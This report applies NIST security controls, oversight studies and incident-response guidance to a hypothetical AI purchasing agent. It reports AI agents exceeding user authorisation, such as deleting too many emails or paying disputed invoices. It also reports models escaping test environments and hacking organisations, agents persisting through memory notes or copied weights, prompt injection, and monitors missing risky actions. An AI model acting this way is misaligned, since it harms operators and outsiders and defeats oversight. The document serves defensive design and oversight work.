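Human approval becomes impractical if the manager has to approve everything the purchasing agent does. At 2,000 payments a month and five tool calls per payment, the manager would face 10,000 requests a month. Spending 30 seconds on each would take 83 hours, about half of a full-time job. Many requests would also be hard to judge in isolation. A search for a supplier's contract looks the same whether the agent is checking an invoice or following instructions hidden in an email. The agent also waits for each answer, which puts pressure on the manager to reply quickly.

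Anthropic told NIST that if a person has to approve every action, they might as well do the task themselves. The person could save time by approving actions without reading them, but that would hardly count as the human oversight that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

### Approval fatigue

People who receive many approval requests tend to stop looking at them closely, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Planting a harmful command and checking who notices it would be a better test.

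Anthropic tested manual approval with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Developers protecting their own files might do better, since the testers had nothing of their own at risk. Anthropic also used the study to support replacing manual approval. Still, the drop during a session is consistent with approval fatigue.

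Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Yan compared three arrangements:

- People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the seven.
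- When a model allowed some actions and referred the rest, people blocked 53.9%.
- People who wrote standing rules in advance blocked about 40%, mainly because they set most rules to "ask" and then said yes.

The second result is the most worrying for a company that hopes to solve approval fatigue by sending people fewer requests. The model referred all seven excessive actions for approval, and people still approved 46% of them. Some of these actions may have been welcome, though. In the first group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to.

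Reviewers may not realise that they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes made errors the automatic checks didn't catch. The programmers readily noticed errors that made a check fail, but they fixed 28 of the 71 hidden ones. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished work at four or five out of five. They spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they found the hidden error, although some of that time presumably went on fixing it.

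*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or limited to controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks. None of these three experiments involved a finance manager with real invoices, so their exact rates may not carry over, but people missed at least 40% of the bad items in all three.

### Anthropic's study of agent autonomy

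Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at what users do outside experiments. It drew on 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, which cover many kinds of agent but show only single calls. It also drew on a separate set of whole Claude Code sessions, nearly all of them programming.

New Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or is interrupted. Anthropic concludes that experienced users switch from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening.

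The interruptions show that people were paying attention, but not that they were catching dangerous actions. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Programmers can also test and undo most of what a coding agent does, but watching the purchasing agent is less useful if the manager has to interrupt before a payment leaves the bank.

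The agent can also stop itself. Anthropic told NIST that on the most complex tasks, Claude stops to ask the user a clarifying question in 16.4% of turns, more than double the rate on the simplest tasks. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments and that product design affects the rate. Such questions would help when a contract is ambiguous, but an agent that has accepted a fraudster's story has no reason to ask. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval.

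Anthropic estimated that 73% of the customers' tool calls had a person involved in some way and that 0.8% were irreversible. Claude classified the calls and tended to overcount human involvement, so 73% is probably too high. Anthropic argues against laws or standards that require approval of every action. It has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but the experiments on fatigue support its view for routine actions.

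### Four ways to involve a person

| Design | What the manager sees | Main weakness | Evidence for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Every search, email and payment | Fatigue | Wide use, and tests in which people missed many bad actions |
| Approve a plan | The invoices the agent intends to pay | The agent may learn something later that changes the plan | Production data on how often users reject plans |
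| Approve by risk tier | Large or unusual payments | Harm that stays within a lower tier | Production data from coding agents |
| Review afterwards | Payments that someone can still cancel | The review may come too late | Mostly argument |

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users evidently give plans more thought, although they may reject them because they prefer another approach, not because they spotted a danger. Anthropic notes that plans must be short enough to read. The harness also has to keep the agent to the plan, as in the CaMeL-style design, or the manager's approval doesn't limit what the agent does next.

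The national agencies recommend sorting actions into risk tiers by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. Claude Code's auto mode already uses tiers. It lets the agent read files freely and edit those inside the project, where developers can review and undo changes, while a separate model checks riskier actions. If that model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions.

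Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would remove over 99% of approvals in Anthropic's sample of customers' tool calls. It would remove far fewer for the purchasing agent, because one in five of its calls is a payment, so the company also needs approval tiers based on payment amount.

*Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) points out that standards don't say where in a system to check such a threshold. It proposes asking whether the system can see the event in time, whether the rule is clear enough to automate, whether stepping in would still help, and whether records could later prove what happened. A €5,000 threshold meets all four criteria, so the gateway should check it. "Pay only what we owe" isn't clear enough to automate fully, so some cases need human review.

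Review afterwards works only if the reviewer has enough information to judge the agent's work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that checking outputs alone can't reliably catch an agent's errors. The manager could judge very little from a list of 12 completed payments without the invoices and contracts. A record of the agent's steps helps only up to a point. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of such records, which found that the agent's built-in assumptions and people's changing criteria still made checking difficult.

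### A payment threshold and split invoices

Suppose the agent can pay up to €5,000 on its own and the manager approves anything larger. If 5% of the 2,000 monthly payments exceed the threshold, the manager gets about five requests per working day. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take about 17 hours a month.

A fraudster can avoid the manager's approval by submitting three false invoices for €4,000 instead of one for €12,000. The agent could also split a legitimate payment. If its instructions are to clear the backlog, two payments of €3,750 go through immediately, while one of €7,500 has to wait for approval.

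The company can add a cumulative limit. Let *a* be the new payment and *S* the total that the agent has paid this supplier without approval in the last 30 days. The manager must approve the payment if

*a* > €5,000 or *S* + *a* > €10,000

| Day | Invoice (*a*) | Earlier payments (*S*) | New total | Threshold alone | With the cumulative limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €4,000 | €0 | €4,000 | Pay | Pay |
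| 4 | €4,000 | €4,000 | €8,000 | Pay | Pay |
| 9 | €4,000 | €8,000 | €12,000 | Pay | Ask the manager |

The fraudster still gets €8,000, so the limit reduces the loss without preventing it. How well it does this depends on some details:

- The 30 days have to roll forward. With calendar months, the agent could pay €10,000 on 31 March and another €10,000 the next day.
- The total should cover all suppliers with the same owner or bank account, because a fraudster may have registered twice.
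- The gateway must reserve the money as soon as a request arrives. Otherwise two sub-agents could both pass the check before either payment counts towards the total.
- The request to the manager should show all three invoices, since the last one looks like an ordinary €4,000 payment when seen alone.

An honest supplier who bills €3,000 a week would trigger the limit with the fourth invoice, so the company could set a higher limit for that supplier based on the contract. A fraudster could stay within the limit and take up to €10,000 every 30 days. To catch this, someone in finance needs to check a random sample of the small payments.

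The manager also needs time to refuse, so the system should never make a payment because a request went unanswered. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes capping each reviewer's workload and pausing low-priority agents when the queue grows. It also suggests planting known-bad actions among the requests to measure how many of them reviewers catch. The company could then tell reviewers which ones they missed. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed 28% of hidden errors in the first round and 51% after seeing their results, although practice may explain part of the improvement. Thresholds have a long record in finance, but these additions for agents are still design proposals.

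### A second agent as approver

The national agencies suggest approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate, and want a person's approval as well when the stakes are high. As with separation of duties, a second agent adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), one agent ran a shop in the company's offices and a second, the "CEO", approved financial decisions. The CEO agent refused over a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many as it refused. Discounts fell by about 80%, while refunds tripled. When an employee proposed fixing the price of onions months in advance, both agents agreed, and another employee had to tell them that US law bans such contracts. Anthropic found that the two agents shared many blind spots, which it attributed to their running on the same model. Requiring the shop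 agent to check prices and delivery times before making an offer worked better than having the CEO agent approve its decisions.

A model may be more cautious as a reviewer than as an agent. *SEAM* (2026) gave agents harmful tasks, and separately showed the same models the same view and asked whether to proceed or stop. Across five model configurations, the reviewer said stop in 53% to 88% of the cases where the agent had gone ahead. But a reviewer that always said stop would score 100%, so a company would also need to count the legitimate payments its reviewer blocks.

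A reviewing agent also needs protection from persuasion. The reviewing model in Claude Code's auto mode sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. This keeps arguments from the agent or text on an infected web page from reaching the reviewer directly. In the study where people caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, this model blocked 89%. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded what the user authorised. In most of these misses, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A reviewer of the purchasing agent could make the same mistake by treating "clear the backlog" as permission to pay a disputed invoice.

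Human and machine errors can overlap too. In Anthropic's study, the model missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and people caught only six of those. If the errors had been independent, people would have caught about 16. Requiring approval from both the model and a person would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

Auto mode comes closest to having operational evidence. Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm. Trajectory Labs separately tested three Claude models in auto mode, and none of its 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded. This is weak evidence that the reviewer helps, because only 0.09% succeeded without it. In *Auto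 mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that approval fatigue is real but wants more independent confirmation. He also doubts that any reviewer of this kind could stop an agent from running a malicious package it had been told to use.

The company can therefore let a second agent block payments or refer them to the manager, but not release payments that the rules require a person to approve. If both agents made the same errors, the second would catch fewer of them, but the manager's check would be no weaker. Anthropic likewise advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If the company applies AC-3(2) to its largest payments, two people must still approve them, and each should examine the invoice before learning what the other decided.

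## Incident response

When a reviewer or a monitor finds that a bad payment has gone through, the company has to stop the agent, work out what happened, repair the damage and decide whether to switch the agent back on. SP 800-53 covers this in its incident response (IR) family. NIST's baselines include that family's four main controls at every impact level.

| Control | What it requires | Verdict | On the purchasing agent |
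|---|---|---|---|
| IR-4, incident handling | Prepare for, detect, analyse, contain and eradicate incidents, and recover from them | Needs reinterpretation | There may be no attacker to remove, and a backup may restore the same fault |
| IR-5, incident monitoring | Track and document incidents | Applies directly | The company records each incident and its outcome |
| IR-6, incident reporting | Have staff report suspected incidents within a set time, and inform the authorities | Applies directly | A clerk who notices a strange payment tells the security team |
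| IR-8, incident response plan | Write a plan that defines which incidents staff must report | Needs reinterpretation | The plan has to cover harm that the agent does by itself |

SP 800-61 Revision 3, NIST's guide to incident response, gives more detailed advice, organised under the six functions of the Cybersecurity Framework. Both the guide and the controls depend on the definition of an incident, and the usual one doesn't fit agents well.

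### An incident without an attacker

SP 800-61 uses the US federal definition of an incident, which covers any event that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system "without lawful authority". It also covers any event that violates, or is about to violate, a law, a security policy or procedure, or an acceptable use policy.

Anthropic's agent deleted two whole sets of emails when its user meant only the emails that were in both. The user lost messages, so availability suffered. But the user had the right to delete them, gave the agent that right and told it to go ahead. The first part of the definition requires a lack of lawful authority, and the agent arguably had that authority. The second part applies only if some policy forbade the deletion, and an ordinary acceptable use policy is unlikely to cover how to interpret an ambiguous request.

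Anthropic told NIST that the same gap runs through its publications, and pointed to how NIST had limited the scope of five of them.

| Document | Subject | What it leaves out, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| AI 100-2 | Attacks on machine learning | Failures that come from design flaws |
| AI 800-1 | Deliberate misuse of models | Accidental harm to public safety |
| AI 600-1 | Risks of generative AI | Misaligned or badly specified goals, which NIST named in the first draft and then dropped |
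| SP 800-218A | Secure development | Deployment and operation |
| SP 800-61 Revision 3 | Incident response | Incidents with no attacker: all seven of its examples begin with "an attacker" |

Anthropic accepts that each of these limits was reasonable by itself. It asks NIST for a shared vocabulary and doesn't expect a strict test, because whether an action was a failure often depends on what the user meant and what happened next.

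The argument is slightly overstated. Anthropic's letter discusses only the first part of the federal definition, and a company can use the second part to close much of the gap. If its policy required agents to ask before deleting more than 50 messages, the lost emails would be an incident under the second part. Some official definitions are also broader. *Issues with Identifying Control System Cyber Incidents* (Control Global, 2024) quotes one from the US Government Accountability Office that covers events "whether resulting from malicious activity or not". But the company has to write the policy before the harm occurs, and a response team trained only to handle attacks may well record the lost emails as the user's mistake.

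Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) similarly separates security failures, in which an agent system loses confidentiality, integrity or availability, from safety failures, which often harm users or society. The deleted emails would probably be a safety failure, because the agent was never compromised. A year later, after testing deployed agents, Microsoft added seven new categories of failure, so a company should expect to revise any list of incident types it writes now.

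NIST has started to make the same distinction. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a workshop in May 2026, proposes one category for attacks on AI and another for "AI-induced incidents", in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm. The word "use" matters because the agent that deleted the emails didn't malfunction in any ordinary sense. But NIST's planned guidance for the second category would concentrate on national security and public safety, which would leave out incidents like the email deletion.

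The idea that an AI incident can happen without an attacker predates current agents. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies, showed the workshop a list from its 2021 white paper that included "unauthorized decisions" among unintentional incidents.

### SI control incidents and near-misses

The fullest official guidance on incident response so far is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published in October. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others had disclosed over the summer that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations.

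The three agencies define an *SI control incident* as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures must serve to define the intended task or ensure human oversight, and the policies can be implicit. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. A *near-miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

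This definition doesn't depend on whether the agent had authority, so it avoids the problem with the federal one. It fits the deleted emails better, though still imperfectly. The user implicitly limited the agent to the overlap, and the agent went beyond it. But the agent may have followed the request literally, which makes "uninstructed" debatable, and the agencies don't set a threshold for "significant". In a press release about the practices, NSA (2026) describes control incidents more loosely, as significant actions with real-world impacts that fall outside the user's intent. The deleted emails easily fit that description.

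The agencies' definition counts an agent that follows a prompt injection as instructed by the attacker, so they don't treat injection as the primary cause of a control incident. They treat deliberately planted backdoors the same way. This distinction makes sense because the remedies differ. Responders to an injection look for the attacker's text and for other agents that read it, whereas a control incident has no attacker to find, so responders have to change the agent or its limits.

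One event can still be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident. According to NIST, NSA and CISA, an AI system is the source of a control incident, and a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. The table applies both definitions to the purchasing agent.

| Event | Cybersecurity incident | SI control incident |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen payment token | Yes | No, because the agent took no action |
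| An infected email orders the agent to pay a fraudster, and it does | Yes | No, because an adversary directed the payment |
| The agent can't find a contract, so it breaks into the supplier's server to get a copy | Yes | Yes |
| The agent pays disputed invoices to clear the backlog | Only if it breaks a law or a relevant policy | Probably, if the sums are significant |

The agencies say some control incidents may fall outside cybersecurity, such as unauthorised financial transactions, unauthorised messages to outsiders and misuse of physical equipment.

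Some cases are hard to classify. A supplier who falsely tells the agent by email that the manager has settled a dispute is an adversary deceiving the agent, but hasn't instructed it to do anything. Responders also won't know at first whether an injection was involved. The company should therefore take the same first steps to limit the harm in every case, and classify the case after someone has read the logs.

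### The ten practices

NIST, NSA and CISA group their ten practices into five stages. The middle column below lists the closest Cybersecurity Framework outcome, and the last column describes what an agent adds to it.

| Practice | Existing outcome | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| **Prepare** | | |
| 1. Technical controls | Least privilege, protected networks, contained incidents | A written task scope for the agent, and limits on copying the model |
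| 2. Organisational readiness | Drills and criteria for judging incidents | Criteria for control incidents and near-misses |
| **Detect** | | |
| 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity | Continuous monitoring | The suspect may be an authorised agent |
| 4. Validating and securing monitors | No close match | The monitor may be an AI model with its own failures |
| **Respond** | | |
| 5. Evidence | Preserved incident data | Evidence of what the model read and which version ran |
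| 6. Mitigation and shutdown | Contained and eradicated incidents | Rules on when to take a model or a test offline |
| **Recover** | | |
| 7. Verifying and strengthening containment | Checks on restored systems | Stronger limits before the agent resumes |
| **Report** | | |
| 8. Coordinating with affected parties | Notified stakeholders | The injured party may be a stranger |
| 9. Notifying government | Notified stakeholders | A report may have no attacker in it |
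| 10. Sharing information publicly | Public updates on recovery | Lessons about how agents behave |

Most of this is established practice applied to AI agents. Of the ten steps under the first practice, eight have a code that links them to the framework, and another refers to SP 800-61. The remaining step, to give agents instructions that clearly state the task's scope and limits, has no reference. Conventional software doesn't need written instructions about the limits of its task. Investigators can compare an agent's actions with a written scope, even though the scope can't force the agent to comply. If the email user's instructions had said "only messages that meet both conditions", it would be clear whether the extra deletions were uninstructed.

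A step with a framework code can still contain something new. One step with two codes is to restrict how an agent could persist, particularly by copying its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or running a model where nobody monitors it. Johnson explains that agents might also leave notes for one another and work together in secret. A company that uses a hosted model can't lose the weights, but its purchasing agent could leave notes in its memory or in a shared calendar, and later runs might follow them.

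Another step is to write a control policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios and to use software to enforce them automatically. The company's policy could have the gateway suspend the payment tool after three attempts to pay an unregistered account.

The fourth practice conflicts with how leading AI developers work now. According to Johnson, the guidance warns against relying solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress in October that leading developers rely almost entirely on AI systems for this because the tests produce too much data for people to read. The company with the purchasing agent has far less to read, so its staff can check a sample of what the monitor cleared.

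An ISACA survey found that 71% of organisations had not run an incident response exercise for AI (Mascellino, 2026, *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*). Microsoft recommends at least one exercise a year with AI-specific scenarios, including some in which the cause is unclear. The company could rehearse a case in which the agent has paid nine disputed invoices overnight and nobody knows whether an email, a new model version or the manager's own wording was responsible.

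### Who the practices are for

The practices are voluntary and mainly concern the training and evaluation of highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Hale (2026) notes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that they focus particularly on unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. The NSA nevertheless urges every organisation that uses AI to adopt them.

For an agent that pays invoices, limited access, a tested way to stop the agent, and regular drills are worth having. Searching for copied model weights is mostly the model host's job.

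The agencies also ask organisations to score the severity of incidents but leave a common scoring method to future work. They say only that severity may depend on factors such as what the agent did and how badly it affected internal or external systems. Until then, the company has to write its own method. It could count an incident as severe if the agent got around a control, harmed an outsider or did something irreversible, regardless of how much money was involved. Companies with different scales won't be able to compare their records, which makes it harder to learn how common serious incidents are.

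NIST has not yet updated SP 800-61. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a NIST bulletin of 2 November, lists the update as future work, along with clarifying what developers, deployers and users are each responsible for. Organisations have had less than two months to try the October practices, so the case for the parts that are new for agents still rests on argument and the summer's failures.

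### Stopping an agent

In a conventional incident, containment usually means disconnecting an infected machine or disabling a stolen account. The purchasing agent has several parts that can keep going separately, so the company needs a fixed order for shutting it down:

1. The gateway rejects every further call from the agent. This takes effect immediately and doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.
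2. The token server revokes the agent's tokens and stops issuing new ones.
3. The harness saves the context and memory of each run, then ends the runs and any sub-agents.
4. Staff turn off the triggers. Otherwise the next email from a supplier would start a new run.
5. The finance team asks the bank to hold or recall recent payments.

Cutting off an agent's access promptly matters most when the agent works quickly. Suppose an agent orders a payment every ten seconds. If staff only disable its account, and the payment service accepts its existing tokens for another five minutes, up to 30 more payments could go out. SP 800-53 has an enhancement, IR-4(5), for automatically disabling a system when it detects specified violations, but NIST's baselines don't include it. An assessor can test a shutdown by triggering it during a run with dummy payments and counting how many still go through.

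A full shutdown would also delay payments to suppliers. Saul (2026), who leads the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to prepare a decision tree showing what they can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing. The company might suspend only the payment tool after one doubtful payment, but stop the whole agent if it had tried to get around a control. Microsoft similarly recommends acting in stages, so that responders can reduce harm within the first hour, before they know the cause.

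Containment may also have to extend beyond the agent that caused the harm. If the fault lies in a model version or a shared set of instructions, every other agent that uses it may have the same fault, even on machines that nobody has attacked. The inventory of agents should let staff find these agents quickly.

Kovrr, which sells software for governing agents, calls stopping an agent a solved problem and considers it harder to establish what the agent did and which actions can be undone. That may be true when somebody has noticed the problem, but nobody can shut down an agent whose escape they haven't detected. According to Johnson, researchers at the leading developers told reporters that hundreds or even thousands of escapes like those of the summer may have occurred.

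### Evidence about behaviour

When an incident starts with an agent misreading a request, responders won't find the malicious files, strange logins or unpatched flaws they look for in an ordinary intrusion. Roval AI's *When an AI agent causes harm* quotes Microsoft's incident response team, which describes the root cause of such an incident as "a probability distribution" shaped by training data, context and user inputs.

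Investigators have to estimate how often the agent takes the harmful action, and a few replays without a failure prove little. An agent that misreads a certain request 5% of the time has a 36% chance of handling 20 replays in a row correctly, so a team that stopped there could easily conclude that the incident was unlikely to recur.

Replays also depend on records that privacy rules may have deleted, so an organisation has to decide how to balance replay against privacy before an incident, as Microsoft points out. The October practices create a similar tension by recommending both single-use infrastructure, which an organisation discards after each task, and the retention of evidence. The company can do both if the harness copies the context, memory and tool definitions to separate storage before it deletes the machine.

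### Recovery when the backup has the same fault

Traditional incident response assumes that staff can isolate a system, patch it and restore it from a backup, according to the consultancy RockCyber's summary of a framework from the Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group. CP-10 in SP 800-53 similarly requires an organisation to be able to return a system to a known state, but for an agent that state may be the one that caused the incident.

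Backups can still repair damage. The user in Anthropic's example can restore the deleted emails from one. Restoring a backup may also remove the cause, depending on what the cause was.

| Cause | Does last month's backup remove it? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A false note in the agent's memory | Yes, if it is older than the note | Delete the note and anything the agent derived from it |
| A bad edit to the standing instructions | Yes, if it is older than the edit | Restore the approved text |
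| A new version of a hosted model | No, because the supplier holds the model | Return to the old version, if the supplier still offers it |
| Permissions that were always too broad | No | Narrow them |
| A model that misreads ambiguous requests | No | Require confirmation before large deletions or payments |

In the last two rows, a full restoration would succeed technically but leave the company as exposed as before. Kovrr makes the same point about eradication, the step in which responders remove the attacker's foothold. If there was no attacker, there is no foothold to remove, and the remedy is usually a decision about permissions.

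The seventh of the October practices, which fits this case well, is to verify and strengthen containment before an agent resumes. A limit outside the model, such as a mail service that requires confirmation before deleting more than 50 messages, is the easiest remedy to verify. If the company only rewrites the agent's instructions, it has to repeat the original request hundreds of times to show that the error has become rare.

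According to Johnson, the guidance also recommends that executives decide whether to pause or restart a project after being informed of the risks. For the purchasing agent, the finance director could make that decision. It should not be made by the person who has to process invoices by hand while the agent is paused, since that person has a strong reason to want it back.

### Reporting and the people affected

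Under IR-6, staff report suspected incidents internally, and the organisation informs the authorities. One set of slides from the May workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguishes formal reports to a government body from information sharing, in which developers, researchers and governments continually exchange what they have learned. The October practices include both, and contact with the people affected.

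Sharing near-misses is useful because they reveal weak controls before anyone gets hurt, but the agencies' definition is so broad that an agent with excessive permissions meets it every day by creating a "reasonably foreseeable" risk. Conventional security has no settled definition of the term either. Van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real propose four categories, based on whether a person or a system intervened and whether the intervention was active or passive. The company could use the distinction between people and systems to decide what to investigate. It could count the calls that the gateway blocks automatically and investigate only unusual patterns, but write up every case where a person happened to catch something the controls had missed.

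Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objected on 3 December that the agencies' guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The criticism is largely fair because the guidance is addressed to whoever runs the agent, although its eighth practice concerns affected parties and an earlier step asks organisations to create a channel through which outsiders can report incidents. When somebody else's agent enters a business's server, the business sees only an intrusion. It doesn't have the agent's logs, may not realise that an agent was involved, and has no obvious person to call. It may hear nothing until the operator notices, and Anthropic noticed only by searching old transcripts.

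In case its agent accesses someone else's systems without permission, the company can have the agent identify itself in every email and outgoing request and give the address of a person who can stop it. The company can also require suppliers to report within a day if one of their agents has accessed its systems without permission. This requirement wouldn't cover an agent run by a stranger, so the company should treat any unexplained access as an ordinary intrusion and preserve its logs without waiting to learn whether a person or an agent was responsible.

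## Testing, certification and what a pass shows

After an incident, someone has to show that the company's purchasing agent is fit to run before the company switches it back on. Auditors, customers and insurers may want the same assurance before any incident. Three controls in SP 800-53 deal with testing.

| Control | What it requires | Verdict | On the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA-2, control assessments | Assess whether controls are in place, work as intended and produce the desired outcome | Needs reinterpretation | The assessor has to decide how many test invoices are enough |
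| CA-8, penetration testing | Have testers attack chosen systems at chosen intervals | Applies directly | Testers send fraudulent invoices as well as attacking the servers |
| SA-11, developer testing and evaluation | Have the developer test the system, record the results and fix flaws | Needs reinterpretation | The model's developer tested it without the company's tools, instructions or suppliers |

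NIST's moderate baseline includes control assessments (CA-2) and developer testing (SA-11), but only the high baseline includes penetration testing (CA-8). The company could therefore pass every assessment it needs without anyone having tried to defraud its agent.

### A control that exists and an agent that behaves

Assessors read documents, interview staff and test mechanisms. To check the agent's €5,000 payment limit, they need only a few test orders just above and below it, because the same code will run next time.

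The agent's standing instructions also require it to ask about any invoice that matches no contract. The assessor can confirm that the instruction exists, that the right person approved it and that the harness loads it at the start of each run. The agent could still pay an unmatched invoice. To measure how often it does, someone has to run it on many such invoices and count the ones it pays.

A control can also exist for months without working properly. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier and retroactively changed one of its ratings for chemical and biological risk. An assessor who checked only that the design included the classifier would probably have missed the gap too.

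Assessments under CA-2 must determine whether controls produce the desired outcome, so an assessor who reads the requirement strictly will want results as well as paperwork. CA-2 doesn't specify how many trials to run or how many failures to accept. This rarely matters for conventional software, but deciding those numbers is most of the work of assessing an agent.

### SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

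A SOC 2 report is an independent accountant's opinion on a service provider's controls. It always covers security and may also cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the tests and any exceptions. The accountant tests the controls that the provider describes. If a vendor's only control on its agent's decisions is "staff review the agent's instructions every quarter", the accountant will check that those reviews took place each quarter.

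ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers how an organisation manages AI. Auditors look for a policy, named responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and a process for correcting mistakes. They normally return every year during the certificate's three-year life. A vendor whose agent pays one false invoice in 50 could still keep its certificate, provided the vendor had assessed that risk, accepted it and followed its own process.

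AIUC-1 comes closest to certifying an agent. In addition to policies and technical safeguards, it requires outside testers to attack the agent itself at regular intervals, including by trying to make it misuse its tools. OWASP's mapping found that it has limited coverage of some areas, such as agent identity and containment. A buyer will still learn more about how an agent behaves under attack from those tests than from the other two documents, though how much more depends on the number of trials and who designed them.

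### How much a clean test rules out

Suppose the agent handles *n* test invoices without a mistake. If its true failure rate is *p*, and the trials are independent, the probability of a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the upper bound is 3/300, or 1%. This test would catch an agent with a higher failure rate at least 95% of the time. It can't rule out a rate of 1%, or ten failures in every 1,000 runs.

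Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), submitted to NIST, says that autonomous agents in critical infrastructure will probably need to be 99.9% to 99.999% reliable, and that no agent came close in March. That comparison is dated because its data covered models released up to late 2025, but the targets still apply. The table shows how many clean trials each target requires and what it would mean for an agent that makes 2,000 payments a month.

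| Reliability | Clean trials needed | Bad payments at that rate | Time to collect the trials from live payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | About 300 | 20 a month | 5 days |
| 99.9% | About 3,000 | 2 a month | 6 weeks |
| 99.99% | About 30,000 | 1 every 5 months | 15 months |
| 99.999% | About 300,000 | 1 every 4 years | 12½ years |

If one trial fails, the company needs about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000 to show 99.9% reliability, and about 470,000 to show 99.999%.

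Simulated trials are much quicker. If each takes a minute, 100 copies of the agent could get through 300,000 in about two days. But the company would need 300,000 different, realistic invoices, each with a known right answer. It doesn't have them, and if it asks a language model to write them, they may well resemble one another more than real suppliers' invoices do.

### Trials that aren't independent or representative

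The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble the agent's future work. Repeating a case adds less evidence than testing a new one. Suppose a vendor reports 300 clean trials from running 30 invoices ten times each. If the agent's mistakes depend mainly on the invoice, those trials count as only about 30 independent ones, and the upper bound is nearer 10% than 1%.

Vendors can also test until they pass. If a vendor builds 20 versions that each fail 1% of the time, there is a 63% chance that at least one will complete 300 trials without a failure. The vendor can then submit that version. A buyer should ask how many versions went through the same test.

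The trials also have to be marked correctly. If the marking catches only half of the agent's mistakes, the true failure rate after 3,000 clean trials could be as high as 0.2% instead of 0.1%. Princeton's researchers found that wrong answers and ambiguous tasks in the benchmarks they used distorted their measurements of reliability.

Conditions also change after the test, for example when a supplier redesigns its invoices, the company adds a tool, or the model's host releases a new version. The Princeton team found that agents often coped with failed connections and garbled responses but coped poorly when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. Newer models weren't always more reliable, and larger ones were sometimes less consistent. When the model changes, the count of clean trials should, strictly speaking, go back to zero, although the company can reuse the test cases.

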